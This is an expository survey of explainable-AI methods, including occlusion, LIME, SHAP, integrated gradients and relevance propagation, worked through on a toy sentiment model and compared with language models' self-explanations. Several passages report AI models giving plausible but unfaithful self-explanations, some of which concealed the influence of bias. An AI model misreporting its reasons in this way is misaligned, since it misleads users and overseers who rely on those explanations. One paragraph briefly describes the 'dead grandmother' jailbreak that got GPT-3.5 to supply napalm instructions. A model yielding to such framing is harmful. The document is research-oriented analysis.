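# Feature-importance and contrastive explanations compared with language models' own explanations

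## What is being explained, and what makes an explanation right?

A large language model computes its output using billions of numerical parameters, and nobody can tell from those numbers why a particular input led to a particular output. Explainable AI is the research field that tries to find those reasons. Two of its established families of methods use a separate algorithm that queries or differentiates the model. Feature-importance methods score how much each part of the input, or feature, contributed to the output. Features may be words, sentences or the fields of a record. Contrastive methods explain why the model gave one output and not another, most often with a counterfactual, which is an edited version of the input that would change the output. Users can also ask a language model to explain its own output. Researchers disagree about how much to trust these self-explanations compared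 with computed ones.

These explanations are local, meaning that each concerns one output of one model on one input. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) discusses the notice that a lender in the United States must send to anyone it refuses a loan, giving the "principal reasons" for the refusal. Lenders now use models too complex to inspect by eye, and a US bank has proposed an algorithm for picking the reasons. A description of the model as a whole, such as that income counts for more than length of employment across all applicants, would not provide these reasons, because income may have made no difference to a particular applicant's refusal.

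### Two words and four values

A made-up sentiment model, small enough to write out in full, makes the different kinds of explanation easy to compare. It is a language model that labels reviews positive or negative, and the review is "not good". Its probability of "positive" depends on which of the two words it receives:

| Input | Probability of "positive" | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| both words removed | 0.5 | a tie |
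| "good" | 0.9 | positive |
| "not" | 0.4 | negative |
| "not good" | 0.1 | negative |

On the full review the model answers "negative", with probability 0.9. Explanations of that answer might look like this:

- Importance explanation: "not" 0.8, "good" 0.3.
- Counterfactual: if the review had been "good", the answer would have been "positive".
- Self-explanation: "The review is negative because 'not' reverses the praise in 'good'."

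The importance scores here come from deleting one word at a time and measuring how far the probability of "negative" falls, which is the simplest of several methods. The self-explanation here is free prose, but a user can also ask the model for important words or a counterfactual. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) gives the example of the review "The movie was boring but visually ok". A model might name "boring" as the word behind its negative answer, or it might say that it would have answered "positive" if "boring" had been "great".

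The four values also show how much a local explanation can differ from a general one. On its own, "good" raises the probability of "positive" from 0.5 to 0.9, but next to "not" it lowers the probability from 0.4 to 0.1. Someone who knew only that "good" is generally a positive word for this model would wrongly expect it to raise the probability in this review.

### What each approach needs to see

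Users who can only send text to a model and read its replies can still obtain a self-explanation. They can also check a counterfactual, for example by submitting "good" instead of "not good" to see whether the answer changes. Text alone is a poor basis for importance scores, however. Deleting "good" from "not good" lowers the probability of "negative" from 0.9 to 0.6, but the answer remains "negative". The word therefore seems to have no influence unless the user can see the model's output probabilities.

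Methods that remove words and observe how the output changes, including the widely used LIME and SHAP, normally work from the model's output probabilities. Gradient methods also need access to the model's internals, because they differentiate the output probability with respect to the vector of numbers that represents each word inside the model (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024, *Usable XAI*). Decomposition methods divide the output score among the inputs by working through the network's layers. They need the model's weights as well, and a separate procedure for each architecture. Wu and colleagues also point out that a label is easier to explain than free text. A model can express the same favourable verdict in many different wordings, so anyone explaining a written answer must first decide whether to explain the verdict or the exact words.

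Methods that need more access to a model often can't be used on commercial ones. Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023) had no access to ChatGPT's gradients in *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, so they could use only methods based on removing words. For confidence figures, they prompted ChatGPT to write a number between 0 and 1 beside its answer. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) designed the tests in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* to need only the model's written answers, because many models were available only through a service that takes text and returns text.

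### How models came to explain themselves

Madsen and colleagues recount that before these systems, a separate model or algorithm usually generated the explanation. Researchers who wanted a model to write its own explanations had to train it to do so. Huang and colleagues describe one such effort, in which Camburu and co-workers trained models on pairs of labels and explanations, with either the explanation or the label first. Accuracy dropped slightly with both orders.

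Instruction tuning, a further stage of training on examples of requests and helpful replies, removed the need to train models specially to explain their answers. An instruction-tuned model follows new instructions, including requests to explain, and often explains without being asked. When Huang and colleagues asked ChatGPT only whether a review of a *Lord of the Rings* film was positive, it said yes and cited the phrases "gorgeously elaborate", "expanded vision" and "Middle-earth", although the last is a place name and expresses no praise.

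With a suitable prompt, a language model can produce output that looks just like that of an importance method. Huang and colleagues asked ChatGPT to score every word of "Offers that rare combination of entertainment and education" between −1 and 1. It gave 0.75 to "entertainment" and "education", 0.5 to "Offers" and "rare", and zero to everything else. The model generated these scores in the same way as any other text, without anyone deleting words or taking derivatives. The scores could still be right. Madsen and colleagues note that the same weights produce both the answer and the explanation, so the explanation could in principle draw on whatever produced the answer. The explanation could also match the model's behaviour if the model imitates people well enough both when it classifies and when it explains.

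### Faithful, plausible and useful explanations

Most later work relies on a distinction that Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) drew in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* between plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. They complained that many researchers conflated the two, and showed that an explanation can have either without the other.

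The two-word model is an example, if we assume that its four values describe it completely. Most readers would accept the explanation "'good' counted in the review's favour, but 'not' outweighed it". That explanation is unfaithful, because with "not" present, adding "good" lowered the probability of "positive" from 0.4 to 0.1. The explanation "the word 'good' made the answer more negative" matches the values exactly, but many readers would take it for a bug.

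Neither property depends on whether the answer is correct. If the model labelled "not bad" as negative because of the word "not", an explanation that cited "not" would be faithful, and it would help someone find the mistake. An unfaithful explanation could hide it. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that the judge believes to be the model's reasoning. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case, because the judge has no reason to question it.

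Agarwal and colleagues applied the distinction to language models' self-explanations. They imagine a model that predicts a patient's risk of epilepsy and cites the white blood cell count and serotonin levels, when the prediction depends on the day of the week of the appointment. A physician would find the stated reasons reassuring. They also argue that training pushes models towards such explanations. Models learn from human-written text, and developers tune them on human ratings of their replies. Raters can judge whether a reply is coherent but not whether it describes the computation. This argument is about incentives and does not measure how often models' explanations are wrong.

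Agarwal and colleagues' demonstration with GPT-3.5 is suggestive but inconclusive. The model refused a request for instructions for making napalm and named "produce" and "napalm" as the important words. When the user wrapped the request in a story about a dead grandmother, the model complied, although "napalm" was still in the prompt. They conclude that "napalm" had not been the basis of the refusal. But the word may have mattered in the first prompt and lost its effect in the new context, much as "good" changes its role beside "not".

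*Walk the Talk?* (Matton et al., 2025) defines faithfulness in a way that suits prose explanations better than word scores do. The definition compares the concepts an explanation presents as influential with those that actually influenced the answer. On a social bias task, the paper reports explanations that hid the influence of bias on the model's answers.

Agarwal and colleagues do not think every user needs a faithful explanation. A student who asks for the value of 5! is better off with 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 than with a description of how the network retrieved 120 from memory. They are surely right about the student, but the multiplication explains factorials rather than the model. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, are stricter. They want explanations that help people act, and they hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful one.

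Explanations can also be judged by their usefulness. Sun's (2026) doctoral thesis at Copenhagen, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, defines utility broadly, as whether an explanation helps people reach their goals. Jacovi and Goldberg had already shown why this kind of usefulness is not evidence of faithfulness. They imagined a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, but they would learn nothing about how the model works.

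A narrower kind of usefulness is simulatability, the degree to which an explanation helps an observer predict the model's outputs on other inputs. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, treat it as a single measure for comparing explanations that otherwise have little in common. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, start from the principle that an explanation faithful to the model should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs, and they measure faithfulness by how much the explanation improves those predictions.

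The two-word model suggests some caution about equating an explanation's faithfulness with how much it helps an observer predict the model's labels. An observer who relied on the explanation "any review that contains 'not' comes out negative" would predict the right label for both "not" and "not good". Yet that explanation leaves out the contribution of "good", which raised the probability of "negative" from 0.6 to 0.9. The counterfactual "without 'not', the answer would have been positive" is entirely faithful, but it does not improve the observer's predictions, because almost anyone would have guessed that the model labels "good" as positive.

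### Why there is no answer key

Those judgements about the two-word model were easy because its four values were given in advance, but nothing comparable is given for real models. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because if they understood the model well enough to judge, they would not need the explanation. For the same reason, nobody can collect a set of correct explanations to train or grade against. Annotators can mark the words they think ought to decide a review's sentiment, but agreement with their marks measures an explanation's plausibility rather than its faithfulness.

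A 20-word review has more than a million subsets of words, and running the model on all of them would still show only what it does. Two models could give the four values above in different ways, one by looking them up in a stored list and the other by applying a rule about negation. Whether that difference matters depends on what an explanation should be faithful to. Jacovi and Goldberg refer to the model's reasoning process, while Shanklin and colleagues refer to its behaviour on a particular input, which is less demanding and seems closer to what a refused borrower needs.

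Every test is therefore indirect. Researchers derive something that should hold if an explanation is faithful, check it against the model's outputs, and rely on an assumption to connect the two. Jacovi and Goldberg found three such assumptions beneath the existing tests, without endorsing them:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.
- On similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar.
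- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and their contributions are independent.

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that all three break down for large language models. The same model can give different answers to the same input on different runs, and removing a comma can change an answer. Models may also keep predicting a sentiment after every sentiment-bearing word is removed, because they rely on what they learned in training. The first problem looks the most manageable, since a researcher can run the model many times. Independence is a deeper problem, and it isn't specific to large models. In "not good", for example, the contribution of "good" changes sign depending on whether "not" is present.

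Indirect tests can also contradict each other. One common check deletes the words that an explanation picks out, and a large fall in the answer's probability counts in the explanation's favour. Another keeps only those words, and a small fall counts in its favour. For example, one explanation of the "negative" answer might pick out "not" while a rival picks out both words. If deleting "not" lowers the probability by 0.8 and deleting both words lowers it by 0.4, the first check favours the shorter explanation. If keeping only "not" lowers it by 0.3 and keeping both words doesn't lower it at all, the second check favours the longer one. Shanklin and colleagues prove that conflicts of this kind can arise between any two of three established measures. They argue that the general idea of faithfulness leaves several choices open, including which comparisons count and how to combine them, and that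 evaluators have to justify those choices by how people will use the explanation.

Some researchers have tried to create cases in which the faithful explanation is known. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) edits a model's knowledge to produce pairs of explanations, one faithful and one not, and then checks how often a test scores the faithful one higher. This does not establish how well the tests work on ordinary answers. In *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2025) propose to stop comparing explanations with ideal ones. They also reject the usual alternative of checking whether the model is sensitive to the inputs that an explanation ranks as important.

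Jacovi and Goldberg responded by arguing for a less strict standard. An explanation is an approximation and loses information, so a determined critic will always find an input on which it fails. They called strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and proposed measuring degrees of faithfulness instead, for a particular model and task or for a particular region of inputs. The importance scores for "not good" are a small example of this lost information. Added together, 0.8 and 0.3 suggest that removing both words would cut the probability of "negative" by 1.1, which is impossible; the actual fall is 0.4.

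## How do feature-importance methods compute their scores?

Feature-importance methods change the input, observe how the output changes, and divide that change among the features. They differ in which changes they make to the input and how they divide the change in output. The made-up sentiment model from the previous section is simple enough to work through each method by hand. Its probability of "positive" is 0.5 for an empty review, 0.9 for "good", 0.4 for "not" and 0.1 for "not good". All scores below measure effects on that probability, so a negative score means a word pushed the model towards "negative".

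### Occlusion

Occlusion is the deletion of one feature at a time, which gave the importance scores in the previous section. In the notation of Huang and colleagues, who applied it to ChatGPT, the score of a word w in a text x is

a(w) = f(x) − f(x₋w)

where f is the model's output and x₋w is the text without w. For "not" this gives 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, and for "good" it gives 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3. A text of d words takes d + 1 runs of the model.

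These scores are easy to check because each one is the result of a single experiment. But deleting one word at a time misses words that can substitute for each other. If a review contains "awful" twice and either one is enough for the model's prediction, deleting just one changes nothing, so both score zero. In "not good", by contrast, the scores add up to too much, as the previous section noted.

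### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) deletes several words at once and uses regression to work out what each contributed. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe a procedure that treats the model as a black box:

1. Keep a random selection of the words, delete the rest, and run the model on what remains. Repeat this many times.
2. Give each shortened text a weight π = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original text and σ is a width that the user sets. Texts close to the original count for more.
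3. Fit a linear formula g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + w_d z_d, in which each z is 1 if the word is present and 0 if it isn't. The best fit minimises the sum of π × (f − g)² over all the shortened texts.
4. Report the coefficients w₁ to w_d as the scores.

To keep the explanation short, Ribeiro and colleagues also limit the number of words that can have a nonzero coefficient.

"Not good" has only four possible versions, so random sampling is unnecessary. No linear formula fits all four values exactly. With equal weights, the best fit has an intercept of 0.675 and coefficients of −0.45 for "not" and +0.05 for "good", and it misses each value by 0.175. But LIME doesn't normally use equal weights. The next table shows how the fit changes when each deleted word multiplies a version's weight by some factor, which is a simplified form of LIME's weighting.

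| Factor for each deleted word | Score of "not" | Score of "good" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (all versions equal) | −0.45 | +0.05 |
| 0.75 | −0.50 | 0.00 |
| 0.25 | −0.66 | −0.16 |
| close to 0 | −0.80 | −0.30 |

As LIME concentrates its weight on versions close to the full text, its scores approach those of occlusion. Whether "good" gets a positive or negative score therefore depends on a setting that most readers of a LIME explanation will never see.

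The scores can still expose faults that don't show up in a classifier's accuracy. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words unrelated to either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to "Atheism".

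Ribeiro and colleagues warn that if the model is highly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggest measuring how badly the formula fits and showing that to the user. The 0.175 error above is such a measure, and it is large for probabilities. Sampling also adds error in longer texts, since two runs of LIME draw different deletions. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation? (2019)* examines such sources of uncertainty in LIME's fitting procedure.

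### Shapley values and SHAP

In the early 1950s the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide the winnings of a team among players whose contributions depend on who else is playing. Applied to a model, the method starts from an empty input and adds the features one by one. It records how much the output changes when each feature arrives, and averages those changes over every possible order of arrival. "Not good" has two orders:

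| Order | Change when "not" arrives | Change when "good" arrives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "not" first | 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 | 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3 |
| "good" first | 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 | 0.9 − 0.5 = +0.4 |
| Average | −0.45 | +0.05 |

The general formula groups together the orders in which the same set of features S comes before feature i:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. v(S) is the output when only the features in S are present, and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction is the share of all feature orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. In a three-word text, for example, the effect of adding a word to the empty text has a weight of 1/3, the effect of adding it to each other word alone has a weight of 1/6, and the effect of adding it to both has a weight of 1/3.

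Shapley proved that this is the only rule with four properties, which the literature calls axioms:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to the whole change in output. Here −0.45 + 0.05 = −0.4, which is 0.1 − 0.5.
- Symmetry: two features with the same effect in every context get the same score.
- Dummy: a feature that never has any effect gets zero.
- Additivity: if the output is the sum of two functions, each feature's score is the sum of its scores for the two.

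Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, extended this result to a class of explanation methods under the name SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). The class contains every method, including LIME, whose explanation is a baseline plus one number for each feature present. They showed that Shapley values are the only scores in this class that satisfy three conditions. The baseline and scores must add up to the model's output, absent features must get zero, and a feature's score must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every context. LIME's usual weights don't produce Shapley values, so LIME must violate the first or third condition. The equally weighted fit above violates the first, since 0.675 − 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.275 and the model's output is 0.1.

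Lundberg and Lee also found weights that turn a LIME-style regression into an exact calculation of Shapley values. If k of the d features are present, the weight is

π = (d − 1) / [ C(d, k) × k × (d − k) ]

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from d. In a four-word text, each version with one word or three words has a weight of 1/4, and each version with two words has 1/8. For the empty and full texts the formula gives an infinite weight, which means that the fit must match those two outputs exactly. The weights are symmetrical, so a nearly empty text counts for as much as a nearly complete one. LIME gives a nearly empty text very little weight. Lundberg and Lee call the resulting method Kernel SHAP.

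The equally weighted fit gave the same scores as Shapley's method only because the review has two words. In longer texts, an equally weighted fit to all versions gives the Banzhaf value, which is another rule from game theory. Sarpong and Commey (2026) explain in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the Banzhaf value weights every set of other features equally. In the three-word text, each of the four contexts would have a weight of 1/4.

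Computing exact Shapley values requires running the model on every subset of the features, which takes 2^d runs for d features. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about 20 features. For longer inputs, one can sample feature orders at random and average the scores over them. This average is correct in expectation, and its variance is inversely proportional to the number of orders sampled. A single order would score "good" at either +0.4 or −0.3, far from the true average of +0.05. Kernel SHAP instead samples subsets and estimates all the scores in one regression. Lundberg and Lee report that it needs fewer runs for similar accuracy.

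Computing v(S) requires a way to handle missing features, because most models can't run without them, and the uniqueness proof doesn't specify one. For text, the usual choice is to delete the absent words or replace them with a mask. For a record such as a loan application, Sarpong and Commey distinguish two main choices. The interventional method fills in the missing fields with values from other applicants, even if those values don't fit the remaining fields. The conditional method averages the model's output over applicants who share the known values. Suppose a model uses only income, and income tends to rise with length of employment. The interventional method gives length of employment a score of zero, but the conditional method gives it a nonzero score because knowing how long someone has worked changes the output one expects from the model.

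Researchers have defended both the conditional and interventional versions. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, whose argument Sarpong and Commey summarise, object that the conditional version confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland object that the interventional version tests the model on combinations of feature values that never occur, such as a top salary with no work history. The first objection seems decisive if the goal is to learn what the model uses. A bank gives an applicant a false reason if it cites length of employment when the model ignores that field. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version, but their approximation assumes that features are independent, and Kernel SHAP uses the interventional version by default.

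### Why the sign of "good" changes

Occlusion scores "good" at −0.3 and Shapley's method scores it at +0.05, and neither score is a mistake. By itself, "good" adds 0.4 to the probability of "positive", and "not" subtracts 0.1. If the words acted independently, the full review would have a probability of 0.5 + 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.8, but it has 0.1. The difference of 0.7 is an interaction, an effect that appears only when both words are present. Any method that gives one number to each word has to assign the interaction to one of the words or divide it between them.

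Shapley's method splits the interaction of −0.7 evenly between the two words, so "good" gets 0.4 − 0.35 = +0.05 and "not" gets −0.1 − 0.35 = −0.45. Occlusion assigns the full interaction to each word, because deleting either one removes it. "Good" then gets 0.4 − 0.7 = −0.3 and "not" gets −0.1 − 0.7 = −0.8. These scores add up to −1.1 because occlusion counts the interaction twice. LIME assigns each word between half and all of the interaction, depending on the weights LIME uses.

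The choice of method therefore depends on what someone wants to know. Occlusion measures how deleting "good" would change the model's output for this review. Shapley's method divides the whole drop from 0.5 to 0.1 between the two words, and each word's share includes its effect when the other is absent.

The scores also depend on the starting point. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with a model that multiplies two numbers and is given the input (1, 1). Each feature gets half the credit when the starting point is (0, 0), but the second feature gets all of it when the starting point is (1, 0), because only that feature changed. Similarly, if "not good" is compared with the review "good" instead of an empty review, "not" gets the entire drop of 0.8 and "good" gets zero. The next section looks at the evidence on how often such differences arise in real models and how much harm they do.

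### Gradients, integrated gradients and relevance propagation

Someone with access to a network's internals can compute scores from gradients, without deleting any of the input. The gradient for an input number measures how fast the output changes as that number changes slightly. One backward pass through the network computes the gradients for all the input numbers. Multiplying each gradient by its input number gives a simple importance score.

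Gradients miss an input's importance where the output has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets a score of zero, even though the output would be 0 if x were 0.

Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline input x′ and moves in a straight line to the real input x, accumulating gradients on the way:

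IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α is the fraction of the distance covered. In the flat example with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half, so the integral is 0.5. Multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, the full change in output. In practice, a sum over points along the path approximates the integral, and Sundararajan and colleagues say that 20 to 300 gradient computations suffice.

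For text, the input numbers are the entries of the vector that represents each word, and a common baseline is a vector of zeros for every word. Each entry gets a score, and adding up a word's entries gives the score of the word. The four values of the "not good" model aren't enough for this calculation, because the path passes through words that are only partly present. One formula that fills the gaps smoothly is

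f = 0.5 − 0.1n + 0.4g − 0.7ng

where n and g run from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). At the full review, the gradients are −0.8 for "not" and −0.3 for "good", the same as the occlusion scores. Along the straight path from the empty review, the gradient for "good" falls steadily from +0.4 to −0.3, and its average is +0.05. For "not" the average is −0.45. Integrated gradients thus reproduces the Shapley values on this formula, but a network that gave the same four outputs and behaved differently in between could produce other scores. Sundararajan and colleagues describe such a divergence for the smaller of two numbers, min(x₁, x₂), with an input of (1, 3) and a baseline of (0, 0). Integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, which is the smaller number at every point along the path, while the Shapley calculation splits it equally. They call the preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

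Integrated gradients has its own version of efficiency, called completeness: the scores add up to the change in output from the baseline, f(x) − f(x′). *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method (2022)* points out that this lets a reader treat each score as a portion of that change. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline where the output is close to zero, so that the scores divide up the output itself. The empty review doesn't meet this condition because its probability is 0.5. The scores for "not good" therefore add up to −0.4, the change from 0.5 to 0.1, rather than to the output of 0.1.

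Layer-wise relevance propagation also works backwards through the network, but it passes down shares of the output instead of gradients. It begins by assigning the output score to the final unit as "relevance". Each unit then divides its relevance among the units that fed into it, in proportion to what each contributed, and this continues down to the input. If a unit with relevance 1 received contributions of 3 and 1, it passes back 0.75 and 0.25. Sarpong and Commey give the basic rule as

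Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) × Rⱼ

where zᵢⱼ is the contribution of unit i to unit j, and k runs over all the units that feed j. The total stays the same from layer to layer. The rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. With 3 and −2.9 the total is 0.1, and the shares become 30 and −29. A common variant adds a small constant to the denominator to prevent this.

Relevance propagation can give different scores to two networks that produce identical outputs on every input. Sundararajan and colleagues regard that as a defect and require that such networks get the same scores. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method (2023)* lists SHAP among the methods that meet this requirement. The previous section described two models that produce the same four values, one using a stored list and the other using a rule about negation. A method that meets the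 requirement can never tell them apart. Relevance propagation can't reliably tell them apart either, because its scores can also vary with details of construction that have no bearing on reasoning.

### Scoring a model that writes text

All of these methods need a number to explain. A classifier outputs a probability, but a model that writes summaries or answers outputs text. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) adapts the deletion-based methods to text outputs in a framework called MExGen.

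MExGen first turns the output into a number with a function called a scalarizer. If the model's probabilities are available, the scalarizer keeps the original output fixed and measures how probable it would be given the altered input. For an output of ℓ tokens (words or pieces of words) y₁ to y_ℓ, it takes the average log probability:

S(x) = (1/ℓ) × Σₜ log p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x)

Suppose the original output has two tokens with probabilities 0.8 and 0.5, and deleting a sentence from the input lowers the first to 0.2 and leaves the second unchanged. The average log probability falls from −0.46 to −1.15. The sentence's occlusion score is the difference, 0.69, which means that deleting it halved the geometric mean of the token probabilities. This calculation requires probabilities for the model's entire vocabulary, because a deletion can make an original token so unlikely that a service reporting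 only the few most likely tokens may omit that token.

If only text is available, MExGen lets the model write a new output from the altered input and measures how similar it is to the original output. It can do this by comparing vectors that represent the meaning of each text, or by using a separate model to estimate whether the original implies the new version. Whether the scores explain the output's meaning or its exact wording depends on whether they use similarity or log probability. If "The film is poor" becomes "It's a bad movie", a similarity measure may show almost no change, while the log probability of the original wording may have fallen sharply. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that these different measures, called scalarizers, ranked the parts of the input differently, and they recommend log probabilities where available.

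PartitionSHAP, the default method for text in the SHAP software, calculates a separate set of scores for each output token. Monteiro Paes and colleagues added these sets together to compare PartitionSHAP with their own methods. This is valid because, by the additivity axiom, adding the scores for each token's log probability gives the same result as scoring the sum of the log probabilities.

The second problem is the length of the input. MExGen divides the input into paragraphs, sentences, phrases or words, and can exclude parts that don't need scoring, such as the question or the fixed wording of a prompt. It scores larger units such as sentences first, then splits the highest-scoring sentences into phrases or words, keeps the others whole, and recalculates the scores.

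MExGen also restricts the deletion methods so that the number of runs grows in proportion to the number of units:

- Leave-one-out is occlusion, with one run for each unit.
- C-LIME is a version of LIME that uses ten altered inputs per unit and, in most of the experiments, removes at most three units at a time.
- L-SHAP is a local version of the Shapley calculation. It considers only the two units on either side of the one being scored, and removes at most two of them along with it. That leaves 11 contexts per unit, and so at most 22 runs, many of which serve neighbouring units too.

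At ten runs per unit, scoring every word in a passage of eight 20-word sentences with C-LIME would take 1,600 runs. Scoring the eight sentences first takes 80. Splitting the highest-scoring sentence into words leaves 27 units (seven sentences and 20 words), which take another 270 runs, for a total of 350. The savings matter when every run is a paid request. The LIME software makes 5,000 runs for each explanation by default. Huang and colleagues reduced this to ten per token, or 183 runs on average for their short film reviews, and each explanation of a ChatGPT answer still took about 20 minutes.

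In 2026, Hong and Roth applied the framework to more recent models, using answers that three models with seven or eight billion parameters gave to questions about short passages. They used the L-SHAP version and the models' probabilities, scored the sentences first, and then split only the highest-scoring sentence into words.

These shortcuts have drawbacks. Because C-LIME and L-SHAP use only inputs close to the original, their scores tend to resemble occlusion scores, for the reason the LIME table illustrated, and needn't add up to the difference between the full input and an empty one. L-SHAP can also miss repeated information. If a passage gives a date in its second and eighth sentences, L-SHAP never removes both together, so both may score close to zero. C-LIME can remove any pair, so it has a chance of detecting the repetition. If the first pass ranks the wrong sentence highest, the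 words that mattered never get individual scores.

### What a score allows a reader to conclude

An importance score is incomplete without the choices used to compute it. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting these choices. A full statement of the Shapley score for "good" would be that the word raised this model's probability of "positive" by 0.05, with an empty review as the baseline, absent words deleted, and both orders of adding the words counted equally.

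*From XAI to Stories* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) gives a more practical example, in which a model forecasts a household's energy use for the coming week. SHAP assigns +0.23 to last week's consumption, −0.15 to the week of the year and +0.08 to the number of holidays. A reader can conclude that high use last week raised the forecast, the season lowered it, and the number of holidays raised it by less. If those were the only features, the forecast would be 0.16 above its baseline.

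A Shapley value is an average over contexts, so it may not match the effect of any actual edit. The +0.05 for "good", for example, matches neither of the two changes it averages. Likewise, the reader can't conclude that the forecast would fall by 0.08 without the holiday. An occlusion score does describe an actual edit, but only the deletion of that one feature from that one input.

A feature can score zero even if the model uses it. The dummy axiom guarantees that a feature the model never uses gets a Shapley value of zero, but a word that raises the output in some contexts and lowers it by the same amount in others can also average out to zero. In the LIME table, "good" scored exactly zero at a factor of 0.75, although it changed the output in both contexts.

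The scores describe a model's behavior, not causes in the world. The holiday's +0.08 would be the same even if holidays had no effect on energy use and the forecasting model had picked up a coincidence in its training data.

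## When do feature-importance scores mislead?

A correctly computed importance score can still mislead people about a model. Some methods run the model on inputs that make no sense, and some give much the same result for a trained network as for a random one. Others are mathematically sound but measure something other than what their users want to know.

### Inputs unlike any the model was built for

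Deletion-based methods score a feature by running the model without it, which may produce inputs unlike any in the training data. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, describe a model with three features, the third of which is always the product of the first two. If the first two are 2 and 3, the third must be 6. To measure what the first two contribute on their own, the interventional version of SHAP replaces the 6 with values from other records, perhaps −1. No real record has that combination, so the model's output depends on how it extrapolates, but that output still enters the scores for an ordinary record.

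Someone who controls a model can deliberately make its feature-importance scores misleading. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built classifiers that discriminated on a protected attribute on realistic records but not on the unrealistic ones that the explanation methods generate. The scores reflected the classifiers' behaviour on the unrealistic records, so the classifiers looked fair. For example, a lender's model could reject women on genuine applications but use income alone whenever an applicant's age and employment history are inconsistent. The explanation of a woman's refusal would then probably cite her income.

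The attack needs a dishonest developer, so it doesn't show how often LIME and SHAP go wrong on ordinary models. It matters most for audits, where the developer may have something to hide. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence. An auditor could also expose the lender's trick above by submitting pairs of realistic applications that differ only in the applicant's sex.

Language models may handle odd inputs better, since their training text is full of fragments and typing errors. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) still requires, for an attribution to be faithful, that the model's training covered the kind of altered input that defines the scores. It also requires that the scores predict, within a stated tolerance, the effects of altering the input. Someone who deletes sentences from a prompt to a commercial chatbot can check the scores' predictions but usually can't check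 what the training covered.

### What counts as "absent"

The conditional version of SHAP avoids impossible records by averaging over real records that share the known feature values, but it can also mislead by giving credit to features the model doesn't use. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, trained a linear model on records of 442 diabetes patients with ten features. The model used only body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement, but the conditional scores for the other seven features were not zero.

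When Sundararajan and Najmi added a tiny amount of noise to patient data, all ten features got identical scores. With the noise, no two patients have exactly the same value for any feature, so revealing any one feature identifies the patient and therefore the model's output. The first feature revealed gets credit for the whole change in the model's output, and averaging over all orders gives each feature a tenth of it. Treating nearby values as equal prevents this, but the scores then depend on how close values must be to count as equal.

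Kumar and colleagues show that conditional scores also change when a record contains the same information twice. Suppose the two-word sentiment model also receives a flag that is on whenever "not" appears. Revealing the flag then has the same effect as revealing "not". In a third of the possible orders, "good" comes first and adds 0.4 to the probability of "positive". In the other two thirds, it comes after "not" or the flag and subtracts 0.3. The score of "good" changes from +0.05 to −0.07, although the model gives the same answers as before. Kumar and colleagues point out that if a harmless-looking field perfectly matches a sensitive one, the scores in a fairness audit will depend on whether both fields or only one are counted as features.

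The choice between interventional and conditional scores has been called a "catch-22". The usual reply is that the two versions answer different questions. Interventional scores suit someone who wants to know which fields the model uses. But someone investigating whether a lender's model uses postcode as a stand-in for ethnicity may want conditional scores, because ethnicity can then get a nonzero score even if the model never receives it directly. This reply seems right, but it leaves the choice to the person asking for the explanation, and SHAP charts are rarely labelled with the version used.

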